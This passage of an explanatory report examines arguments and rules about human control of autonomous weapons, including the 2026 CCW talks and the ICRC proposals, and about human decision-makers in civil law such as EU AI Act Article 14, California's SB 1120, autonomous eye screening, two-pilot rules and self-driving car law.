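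Andreas Matthias, a philosopher, described a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. But some machines keep learning after they leave the factory, so neither the maker nor the user can fully predict them. Matthias concluded that sometimes nobody could fairly be blamed for what such a machine did. He was writing about learning machines in general, not only weapons.

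Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a human pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow considered three candidates for blame here:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could make choices they had not foreseen.
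- The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target.
- The aircraft cannot suffer, so punishing it would be pointless.

Sparrow also argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong. He compared the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for an officer to control fully but is not mature enough to take the blame.

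One reply is that the commander is responsible for taking the risk, just as someone who releases a dangerous animal in a crowd can't escape blame by saying that the animal chose whom to bite. This argument works when the commander knew, or should have known, that the weapon might attack people who had surrendered, but it is weak when the weapon passed every test and then did something nobody expected. Blaming the commander then would break the HAVEit principle that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability, and it could make the nearest person a scapegoat.

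*War Torts* (2016), by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, proposes putting the duty on governments instead. A state would have to pay for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, even if no individual had intended them. Victims could claim compensation from the state, which would have a reason to buy safer weapons. Nobody would go to prison, though, so the proposal would not satisfy people who think that a war crime requires a guilty person.

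Wars fought by people also leave many deaths for which nobody is held responsible. Many people can contribute to an error like the mistaken US strike on the girls' school in Iran without any one of them committing a crime. A weapon that recorded how it chose each target, as the Senate's draft defence bill would require, might make responsibility easier to trace than it is now. Sparrow's argument therefore shows that certain unpredictable weapons need new liability rules or should stay out of use, but not that every autonomous weapon creates a gap in responsibility.

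### Law written for human judgment

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to take precautions, and to call off attacks that would do disproportionate harm. An attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The law doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Suppose a lorry full of ammunition is parked beside a clinic, and a strike on it would probably kill four civilians. Whether that harm is excessive may depend on whether the ammunition would reach a major battle tonight or sit in a warehouse for a month.

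Critics of autonomous weapons draw two conclusions from this, which people often treat as one. The first is that machines are not good enough at such judgments. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 studies published from 2013 to 2023 and found that attempts to turn the law of war into software had mostly failed. They knew of no practical way to reproduce a proportionality judgment. Those studies are old by the standards of AI, and the finding applies mostly to software with hand-written rules. Current models can discuss the lorry and the clinic at length, but testing whether they judge well is difficult because a test needs correct answers, and experienced officers would disagree about some of them.

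The other conclusion is that the law requires a person to judge, however good the machine is. Asaro argued that the law of war presupposes human decision-makers, much as a court presupposes human judges. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the United Nations expert group on these weapons, described a related concern to Reuters in March 2026, in a report ThePrint carried. He said some states think new rules are needed because the law of war places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

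Russia and the United States reply that existing law is enough. The law binds the people who plan and launch an attack, and it doesn't expressly say that a person must pick every target. A commander who understands how a weapon behaves and what is in the area can judge proportionality before launching it.

The strength of this reply depends on how long the commander's judgment stays valid. A commander who releases a drone for a ten-second attack on an empty road can be fairly sure that nothing will change. If the drone searches for six hours, a bus may arrive or the enemy may surrender, making the commander's judgment out of date. So the law's reliance on human judgment is a good reason to limit how long and how widely a weapon may search, but a weaker reason to ban it altogether. States could also amend the law to accept a machine's judgment, and the law's current assumptions can't settle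 whether they should.

### Machines that fail together

Copies of an autonomous weapon may all run the same software, so an unusual uniform or enemy trick that fools one will probably fool the others. Soldiers are less likely to all make the same mistake because their training, experience and moods differ. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, described this danger in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He argued that the weapons could repeat a mistake until someone managed to stop them.

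An invented example shows why an average error rate can miss this. Suppose an army has 100 checkpoints, each of which makes one difficult decision a day. Soldiers get 2% of these decisions wrong, independently of each other. Machines get only 1% wrong, but the same conditions fool all of them at once. The average number of errors a day is

soldiers: 100 × 0.02 = 2

machines: 100 × 0.01 = 1

The machines make half as many errors as the soldiers, but they make them all on the same days. About once every 100 days, the machines at every checkpoint make the wrong decision. The soldiers would make ten or more errors in a day only about once every 29,000 days, or 80 years.

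Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths should still choose the machines, so the argument holds only if a hundred wrongful shootings in one day are worse than the same number spread over months. That seems plausible when the shootings happen on a border, where they might start a war, or when an enemy can choose the day by hacking the software.

People also fail together, for example when a whole battalion receives the same false intelligence. Software has an advantage here because one correction can reach every copy overnight. An army could reduce the danger further by using several independently built systems, updating them at different times and limiting how many operate at once. Evidence could show whether these engineering measures work.

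### What would defeat each argument

Arkin's comparison of a robot with a soldier bears directly on claims about how well machines behave, but much less on claims about who should decide.

| Argument | Does Arkin's case answer it? | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines judge the law badly | Yes, if robots perform as he hoped | More reliability |
| Identical machines fail together | Only partly, because a better average can hide a rare disaster | Reliability of the whole fleet, including varied software and limits on numbers |
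| Nobody is responsible | Only partly, through fewer crimes and better records | Better accountability rules, along with weapons whose behaviour people can predict |
| The law requires a person to judge | No | A treaty or an agreed reading of the law |
| Killing by machine violates dignity | No | Nothing empirical; one has to reject a moral premise |

An argument that no evidence can refute may still be outweighed. Someone can believe that killing by machine wrongs the victim but is worth doing if it saves enough other people, perhaps ten thousand but not ten. Only people who treat dignity as an absolute limit can ignore the number of lives saved, and they should be asked whether they would accept ten thousand extra deaths to respect it. Others go further than Arkin and say that if a better machine existed, there would be a duty to use it.

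### What the Red Cross would prohibit

Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended a treaty that would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. It would ban those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the kinds of target, where the weapons may be used, and how long, how widely and on what scale they may operate. It would also keep them away from civilians and require that people be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

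The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons responds to the responsibility gap and to doubts about legal judgment. A commander can't fairly be held responsible for effects that nobody could foresee, or judge in advance whether they would be proportionate. Better engineering could make a particular weapon predictable enough to fall outside this ban, but the proposed ban on targeting people would apply even to a weapon with a perfect record of recognising enemy soldiers.

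Under these rules, the Bullfrog turret could shoot at drones by itself, subject to the restrictions. The attack near Bakhmut would be illegal if software picked out the two men, as the drone maker described. The case of the scattered tanks is harder to judge, because the proposal allows drones to target equipment, but a search of 314 square kilometres would probably exceed any sensible limit on area.

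The dignity argument does not explain why the ICRC's proposed ban leaves out tanks. A machine that destroys a tank usually kills the crew, and nobody has considered their deaths individually either. If dignity were the only reason for the ban, the crew would deserve the same protection as a soldier on foot. A legal argument explains the difference better. A tank is military equipment by its nature, while a person may be a civilian, or a fighter who is wounded or trying to surrender, and sensors can have difficulty telling which. But this argument is partly about capability, so better sensors would weaken it, and the ICRC also needs the dignity argument to make its ban permanent.

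On 25 August 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called for binding rules on autonomous weapons and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Three days later, the ICRC published a working paper on what a binding treaty should include (ICRC, 2026).

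### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners would rather state what people must do than list forbidden weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that such control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology. They also wrote that the user must have accurate information about the weapon, its surroundings and the intended result, that people must be able to exercise judgment and intervene in time, and that someone must be accountable.

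By this standard, the operator with a two-second veto over the turret probably lacks meaningful control, and the commander who clears the area in advance more plausibly has it. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in US policy could cover both arrangements. Neither standard sets a minimum number of seconds or square kilometres, so if a treaty used either phrase alone, whoever applied it would have to settle most of the dispute.

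Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition, told the expert group in March that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. This turns Sparrow's argument into a rule: states that want a person to remain answerable must keep that person able to control the outcome. The coalition's claim is too strong if Crootof's alternative works, since a state can pay compensation for a weapon that no individual controlled.

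### The expert group's text

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group met for 30 days in total from 2024 to 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

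The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained at the final session that what the weapon was designed for doesn't matter. As under the US directive, a weapon can fall outside the description if people have chosen the specific group of targets it attacks, but not if they have chosen only a category and the software picks targets within it. The swarm that searches for any tank of the right model would therefore count. The directive, though, classifies a weapon by its intended modes, so a weapon with an unused ability to fire on its own could be autonomous under the report and semi-autonomous under the directive.

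The chair said that the report also calls for control and human judgment "to ensure compliance with international law". It covers responsibility and accountability, and includes measures to reduce risk that depend on people being able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. That last point resembles the ICRC's concern about unpredictable weapons. The chair's summary doesn't mention a ban on targeting people.

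The wording on control became weaker during the talks. A draft of November 2024 would have prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The draft of December 2025, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), still used a version of that phrase. By September 2026 it had become "control and human judgment", which no longer places "human" before "control". On its own, the new phrase could cover control that no person operates, such as Arkin's ethical governor. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new phrase because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript.

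The report also differs from the ICRC's position in a more basic way. If the purpose of human judgment is to ensure that attacks are lawful, the reason for requiring it weakens as machines get better at complying with the law. A government could one day argue that its weapon complied more reliably without a person involved. The report doesn't accept that argument, but the argument is easier to make under its wording than under a flat ban on targeting people.

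States also disagree about when a person has to exercise judgment. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the expert group had earlier discussed whether people could exercise it indirectly, before the weapon selected a target. In September 2026, Türkiye said that the new phrase created no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant, direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. Under that reading, a decision made at launch could be enough. Türkiye also said that it would join the consensus on the report only on the understanding that it created no new obligations.

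Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions and some fundamental changes, though it accepted the result as a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) made a similar assessment.

### How Geneva ended

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. They work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account of the drafting is unusually detailed.

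By Thursday evening, the proposal's main terms were all in square brackets, which diplomats use for disputed text. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", and nobody seemed to know what that was. During the night the treaty's supporters gave up more and more:

1. A "protocol" became an instrument with a *presumption* that it would be a protocol.
2. The presumption disappeared, leaving an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
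3. At about 2 a.m. a new text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions.
4. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to the words removed in the last step. Delegates said informally that its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

The conference adopted the result early on Saturday, 21 November. States have until 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus, and they haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could look half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a binding treaty.

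The decision lets the expert group continue its work, and a binding protocol is still formally possible. But Russia or the United States can block one in 2028 just as easily as in 2026.

### Who wants what

The **United States** largely wants countries to set their own controls under existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. At the conference, the US proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. **Russia** says it sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that human control is important for obeying the law but wants each state to choose what form that control takes, so a state could call almost any arrangement human control.

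**China's** position is less clear. In September it supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say that the rules should be binding. In 2018 it had backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Its definition at the time included only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, so the ban would not have covered most of the weapons that armies want.

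European states are split. On 22 October, an Irish-led group of 50 countries, including France, Germany and Italy, called for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, leading to a draft protocol that year. The United Kingdom did not join the call. It welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a way forward with broad support.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They wanted states to negotiate it within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

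Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a campaign group's tally, found 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in general. Only 76 states had backed negotiations based on the expert group's text, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW. Those 70 make up about 55% of the parties, which is enough to win a majority vote but not to reach a decision by consensus.

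Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. The UN General Assembly is one option, because it decides by majority. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that set up consultations on autonomous weapons. But states can vote for consultations without wanting a treaty, and Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding.

A group of willing states could also write a treaty on its own, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. Five European countries near Russia, including Poland and Finland, announced in 2025 that they were leaving it, because they thought they might need the mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that joined, and some of them might leave once they expected to fight an enemy that had the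 weapons.

On 3 December, twelve days after the conference ended, the ICRC published its latest call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would be narrower than a treaty covering all autonomous weapons. It would let countries build turrets like the Bullfrog, and it would apply where the dignity argument is strongest.

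## Civil laws that require a human decision-maker

The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, but hospitals, airlines and car makers have to follow rules that other people wrote. Those rules make four different demands:

- A person must be present. Airliners carry two pilots even while the autopilot flies, and bills in several US states would put a safety operator in driverless lorries.
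- A person must approve each decision before it takes effect.
- A person must be able to override the machine, which otherwise acts or advises by itself.
- A person with a particular licence must make the decision. Prescribing drugs usually works this way, though Utah has let software renew some prescriptions in a trial.

An inspector can check a presence rule by counting the people there, but those people may contribute nothing. An approval rule guarantees that someone agreed, though perhaps without thinking, and an override rule doesn't guarantee even that. Licence rules are the hardest for a machine to satisfy, because software isn't a doctor even if it outperforms every doctor in a state. Many laws combine two or more of these requirements.

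### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest override rule. Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It would apply, for example, to a hospital's high-risk software that reads chest scans and decides which patients a radiologist sees first. The Act does not cover military systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the five-paragraph text as it stood in July 2026.

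Paragraph 1 requires designers to build the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A company that sold the scan software with no way to see or change the queue would break this rule.

Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. It is especially meant for risks that remain after the maker has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy.

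Under paragraph 3, oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The maker can build safeguards into the product, specify steps for the user to take, or both. For the scan software, the maker might add a button that moves a patient up the queue and instruct the hospital to have a radiologist reread 20 low-priority scans every evening.

Paragraph 4 lists what the maker must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

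- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Applying the last item in medicine takes some thought, because switching off a ventilator does not put it in a safe state.

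Only paragraph 5 requires human approval. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, border control, migration and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. This is close to the HAVEit principle on responsibility and ability. The hospital must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system is putting patients at risk, it must suspend use and tell the maker and the authorities.

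Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of cases per overseer. A radiologist who gets four seconds for each scan is in much the same position as the turret operator with a two-second veto. The best legal argument against allowing so little time probably rests on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. The clause on automation bias is also weak, because people who know about a bias can still be affected by it.

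High performance doesn't exempt a system from Article 14. Even if the scan software outperformed every radiologist in Europe, the hospital would still need someone able to overrule it. Paragraph 3 allows lighter oversight when the risks are lower, so better performance could reduce the overseer's work but not remove the need for an overseer.

### Later dates, and a split between products

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it a few days earlier. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk in themselves, such as ranking emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

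An AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if certain EU laws cover the product and require an outside body to assess it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists these laws in two sections. Section A includes medical devices, laboratory tests, lifts and toys, and Article 14 will apply to these directly. Section B includes cars, trains, drones and, since July 2026, machinery. For these, the EU plans to write matching requirements into each industry's law. A European rule on who must supervise a self-driving car will therefore come from vehicle law and could differ from Article 14.

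The 2026 amendments may also narrow Article 14 for medical devices. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where the laws in Section A already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it can limit the Act's requirements there. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendments also clarify that software that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as a safety component if its failure creates no danger.

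If a maker sells the scan software before August 2028 and never significantly changes its design, Article 14 may not apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives makers a reason to keep an old design even when a significant change would make it safer.

### Denials of care in California

In California, when a doctor requests a treatment, the patient's health plan can check whether it is medically necessary before agreeing to cover it. *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024) prohibits software from deciding to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, and they must consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances.

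If a health plan's software classifies a heart scan requested by a doctor as unnecessary, the plan can't refuse the scan on that basis. A clinician has to review the request, normally within five business days, or within 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. If the clinician refuses, the plan must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible.

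The software may still approve the scan by itself. The law restricts it only where its mistakes are likely to be worst, because a wrongful denial can lead to a patient's death, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the plan money. This limit is sensible and more precise than requiring a person to approve every decision.

Before SB 1120, California law already barred any "individual" other than a licensed clinician from denying care for medical reasons, according to a California Assembly analysis. Software is arguably not an individual, and SB 1120 made clear that it may not deny care for those reasons either.

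Health plans must periodically review their software and revise it to maximise accuracy, but the software may never deny care. In a statement from the California Senate, the bill's supporters gave two reasons for this. One was that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand a patient's medical history", which better software could remedy. The other came from Tanya Spirtos, president of the California Medical Association, who said that AI should never replace a trained physician's "expertise and compassion", an objection that applies to any software. The law follows the second reason, since it bars software from denying care however accurate it is, although the first reason is easier to defend.

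SB 1120 sets no minimum time for the clinician's review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case when they rejected claims in batches. Cigna disputed ProPublica's description of the process. A 1.2-second review could hardly satisfy the duty to consider a patient's history, but an inspector would need the plan's computer logs to prove how long the review took.

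Other states have passed similar laws, but the wording differs in important ways. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI output as the "sole basis" for a denial, while Texas bars AI from making adverse determinations, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Under Nebraska's wording, an insurer that also considered one other fact could perhaps rely almost entirely on AI. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports that seven more states passed laws in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen.

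KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* reported that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 meant to override most state regulation of AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the insurance rules stand unless Congress or the courts remove them.

### An eye test that no doctor reads

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor looking at the images. The system, IDx-DR, was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had allowed in any field of medicine. Staff at an ordinary clinic take photographs of the patient's retinas and upload them. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA approves landmark AI device*, the software then gives one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or "rescreen in 12 months".

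The machine has more authority when its result is negative than when it leads to a referral. A specialist examines referred patients and can correct a false alarm, but after a negative result it may be a year before anyone looks at the patient's eyes.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) described the evidence behind the decision. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software with expert readers who had better images. Before the trial, they discussed two targets with the FDA: the software should detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of the others (its specificity).

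They could fully analyse 819 patients. The software found 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not:

sensitivity: 173 ÷ 198 ≈ 87.4%

specificity: 556 ÷ 621 ≈ 89.5%

After statistical adjustment, these figures became 87.2% and 90.7%, both above their targets. The software missed 25 people with the disease but caught every case of the most severe forms. Sensitivity beat its target only narrowly, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been below the target.

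In earlier studies that used the same standard but different patients, eye doctors had detected between 33% and 73% of cases. The comparison with no examination may matter more, because fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had their eyes checked as often as recommended. A machine that misses one case in eight can still prevent a lot of vision loss among people who would otherwise not see an eye doctor.

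The FDA gave IDx-DR authority to test only for diabetic eye disease, and only in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of that disease. In the trial, it did not flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma that an eye doctor might have noticed.

Authority over the diagnosis moved from the clinician to the system, and the system's maker accepts liability in the clinician's place, at least by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system.

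The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* also created a new device category that later products could fit into. The category's rule, which Innolitics reproduces, requires makers to base their software checks on a comprehensive analysis of what could go wrong. A second system, EyeArt, received clearance in 2020.

SB 1120 doesn't conflict with this, since it governs health plans that refuse care a doctor has requested. But a result of "rescreen in 12 months" also keeps a patient from seeing a specialist, and the FDA let a machine make that decision after a trial of 900 people. The rules may differ because a health plan saves money by denying care, whereas a clinic that tests someone's eyes has little to gain from missing the disease.

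Article 14 probably wouldn't bar such a system in Europe either. It would require that someone be able to disregard the system's result, but not that a person read each image.

### Two pilots

Both EU and US operating rules require at least two pilots on an airliner. Manufacturers must separately show how many crew members an aircraft needs, based mainly on the crew's workload. A new jet could pass the workload test with one pilot and still need two to carry passengers, because the operating rules contain no exception for aircraft with good automation.

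On long flights, airlines usually carry three or four pilots, who take turns to rest while two stay at the controls. Under a proposal called extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but only one would stay at the controls during the cruise. An airline could then fly some long routes with only two pilots. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on such a system for the A350. A more radical proposal, single-pilot operations (SiPO), would use one pilot for the whole flight.

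The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. EASA's standard was a level of safety "at least equivalent to current multi-crew operations". Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) completed the main assessment, *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, in June 2025. A companion report by Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) gives a preliminary list of the risks of flying with one pilot for the whole flight.

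EASA concluded that, with today's cockpits, equivalent safety between eMCO and two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The study found no adequate protection against a lone pilot collapsing, becoming exhausted, falling asleep or making a mistake that nobody else was there to catch, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). That headline overstates the conclusion, because EASA found insufficient evidence that one pilot was as safe as two but did not rule the idea out for good.

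The first of those risks can be put in numbers. Aviation doctors have long used a rule of thumb that an airline pilot's risk of sudden incapacitation should not exceed about 1% a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the risk per hour is

0.01 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1.1 in a million

Designers of airliners commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. If the same target applied to a lone pilot's collapse, the share of collapses that could end in disaster would be

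1 in a billion ÷ 1.1 in a million ≈ 1 in 1,100

Cockpit systems would have to detect the pilot's collapse, keep the aircraft safe and wake the other pilot almost every time. Engineers could test a system against that standard. The effect of losing cross-checking is much harder to measure, because nobody records most of the errors that a second pilot corrects.

### The pilots' case, and where the rule stands

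The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, submitted a working paper to the UN's civil aviation body, ICAO. In it, the federation accepts that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but argues that it can't replace one of the pilots. Its position is much stronger than EASA's. It doubts that the new threats "could ever be effectively addressed", and if they can't be, no test result would be enough to justify replacing a pilot.

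The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, is more worried about commercial pressure. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, as an example of such pressure harming design and certification. It wants experts from outside EASA to help identify the risks. FLYER reported that the association considered the 2025 finding clear and the idea of single-pilot airliners stalled.

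Pilots also have jobs to protect, but their arguments still deserve an answer, and security is one of the better ones. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. He needed only a few minutes alone, and eMCO would leave one pilot alone for hours. But the crash could also support giving the aircraft more power to refuse a pilot's commands, which the unions are unlikely to welcome.

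EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reported in January 2025. After the June findings, EASA paused the work, saying it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reported that the agency wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups.

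So the two-pilot minimum remains. The rule contains no performance test, but the regulator has announced the test it would use to decide whether to change it. Airbus and others therefore know roughly what they have to prove, although they don't know how to prove it.

### Who counts as the driver

Pilots' unions are arguing about how many people must be in the cockpit. Lawmakers have had to decide whether the person in the front seat of a self-driving car is still driving.

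UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first international standard for a car that drives itself while the person behind the wheel does something else. It covers automated lane keeping on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, at first only up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h. Someone must sit in the driver's seat, belted and ready to take over. The car checks that the driver is ready by detecting signs such as eye movements and deliberate head or body movements. If the system can't handle a situation, it signals the driver to take over and waits at least ten seconds for a response before it begins to stop the car. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

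The regulation also requires the system to avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver would have avoided. When another vehicle cuts in ahead, one version of this hypothetical driver is assumed to take 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Meeting this performance standard gets the system approved, but someone must still be in the driver's seat, even if the system reacts much faster than a human.

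Regulation 157 governs how manufacturers build cars and leaves each country to decide who is legally driving. In Germany, the person who switches the system on remains the driver even while the car steers itself, though the law lets that person turn their attention away from the road. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a UN treaty of 1968, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment that took effect in 2022 treats this requirement as satisfied while an automated system is driving, if the system complies with the country's technical and traffic rules. The treaty therefore no longer prevents a country from allowing cars without a human driver, but the country has to pass its own law to do so.

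UN vehicle regulators have since gone beyond lane keeping. In January 2026 a working party approved a draft global regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it forward for a vote in June. The draft can cover vehicles with no human driver. Manufacturers would have to present a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe, and let authorities audit how the company manages safety. They would also have to pass tests on tracks and public roads and report on performance after sale. The draft would rely on this evidence for much of the safety assurance that Regulation 157 gets from the person in the driver's seat.

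Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching it in order to step in immediately. A car that is safe only because someone is watching the road doesn't qualify, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act treats a human overseer as a safeguard.

Once the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Suppose the car runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The user-in-charge can't be convicted of an offence over how the car was driven, but the company that obtained the car's authorisation may be fined or lose that authorisation. An insurer compensates the cyclist. The user-in-charge still has to insure the car and make sure children wear seat belts. They lose their immunity if they fail to take over within the time the car allows. If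 a vehicle needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must be responsible for the journey.

The Act requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This benchmark excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who cause many crashes, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still fail to meet it. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

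### Which rules performance could relax

A machine may have to pass one kind of test to be sold and another to operate without a person. Regulation 157 has only the first kind, while the British Act has the second. California's permits for driverless cars also let companies remove the person once they meet set conditions. The last column of the table covers only tests that could remove or reduce the human role.

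| Rule | What it demands of people | Performance test that could relax it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Someone able to override the system; two people to confirm a biometric match | None that removes the overseer, though lower risk can justify lighter oversight |
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed clinician to make each medical denial | None |
| FDA authorisation of IDx-DR | Clinic staff to take the photographs; no doctor to read them | Yes, and the system passed it: sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5% |
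| Two-pilot rule | At least two licensed pilots on board | None in the rule; EASA would require proof of equivalent safety before changing it |
| UN Regulation 157 | A driver in the seat, ready to take over | None |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | Depends on the vehicle, and may be no driver at all | Yes, a safety argument backed by audits and tests |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A user-in-charge or a licensed operator, neither of whom has to watch the road as a driver would | Yes, safety at least equal to careful and competent human drivers |

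## Limits set by suppliers, unions, insurers and the public

Texas allows a truck to drive itself with nobody aboard, and in spring 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight that way between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicles contained some prototype parts. Aurora did so, though it said the trucks were safe without the person, whose role did not include driving.

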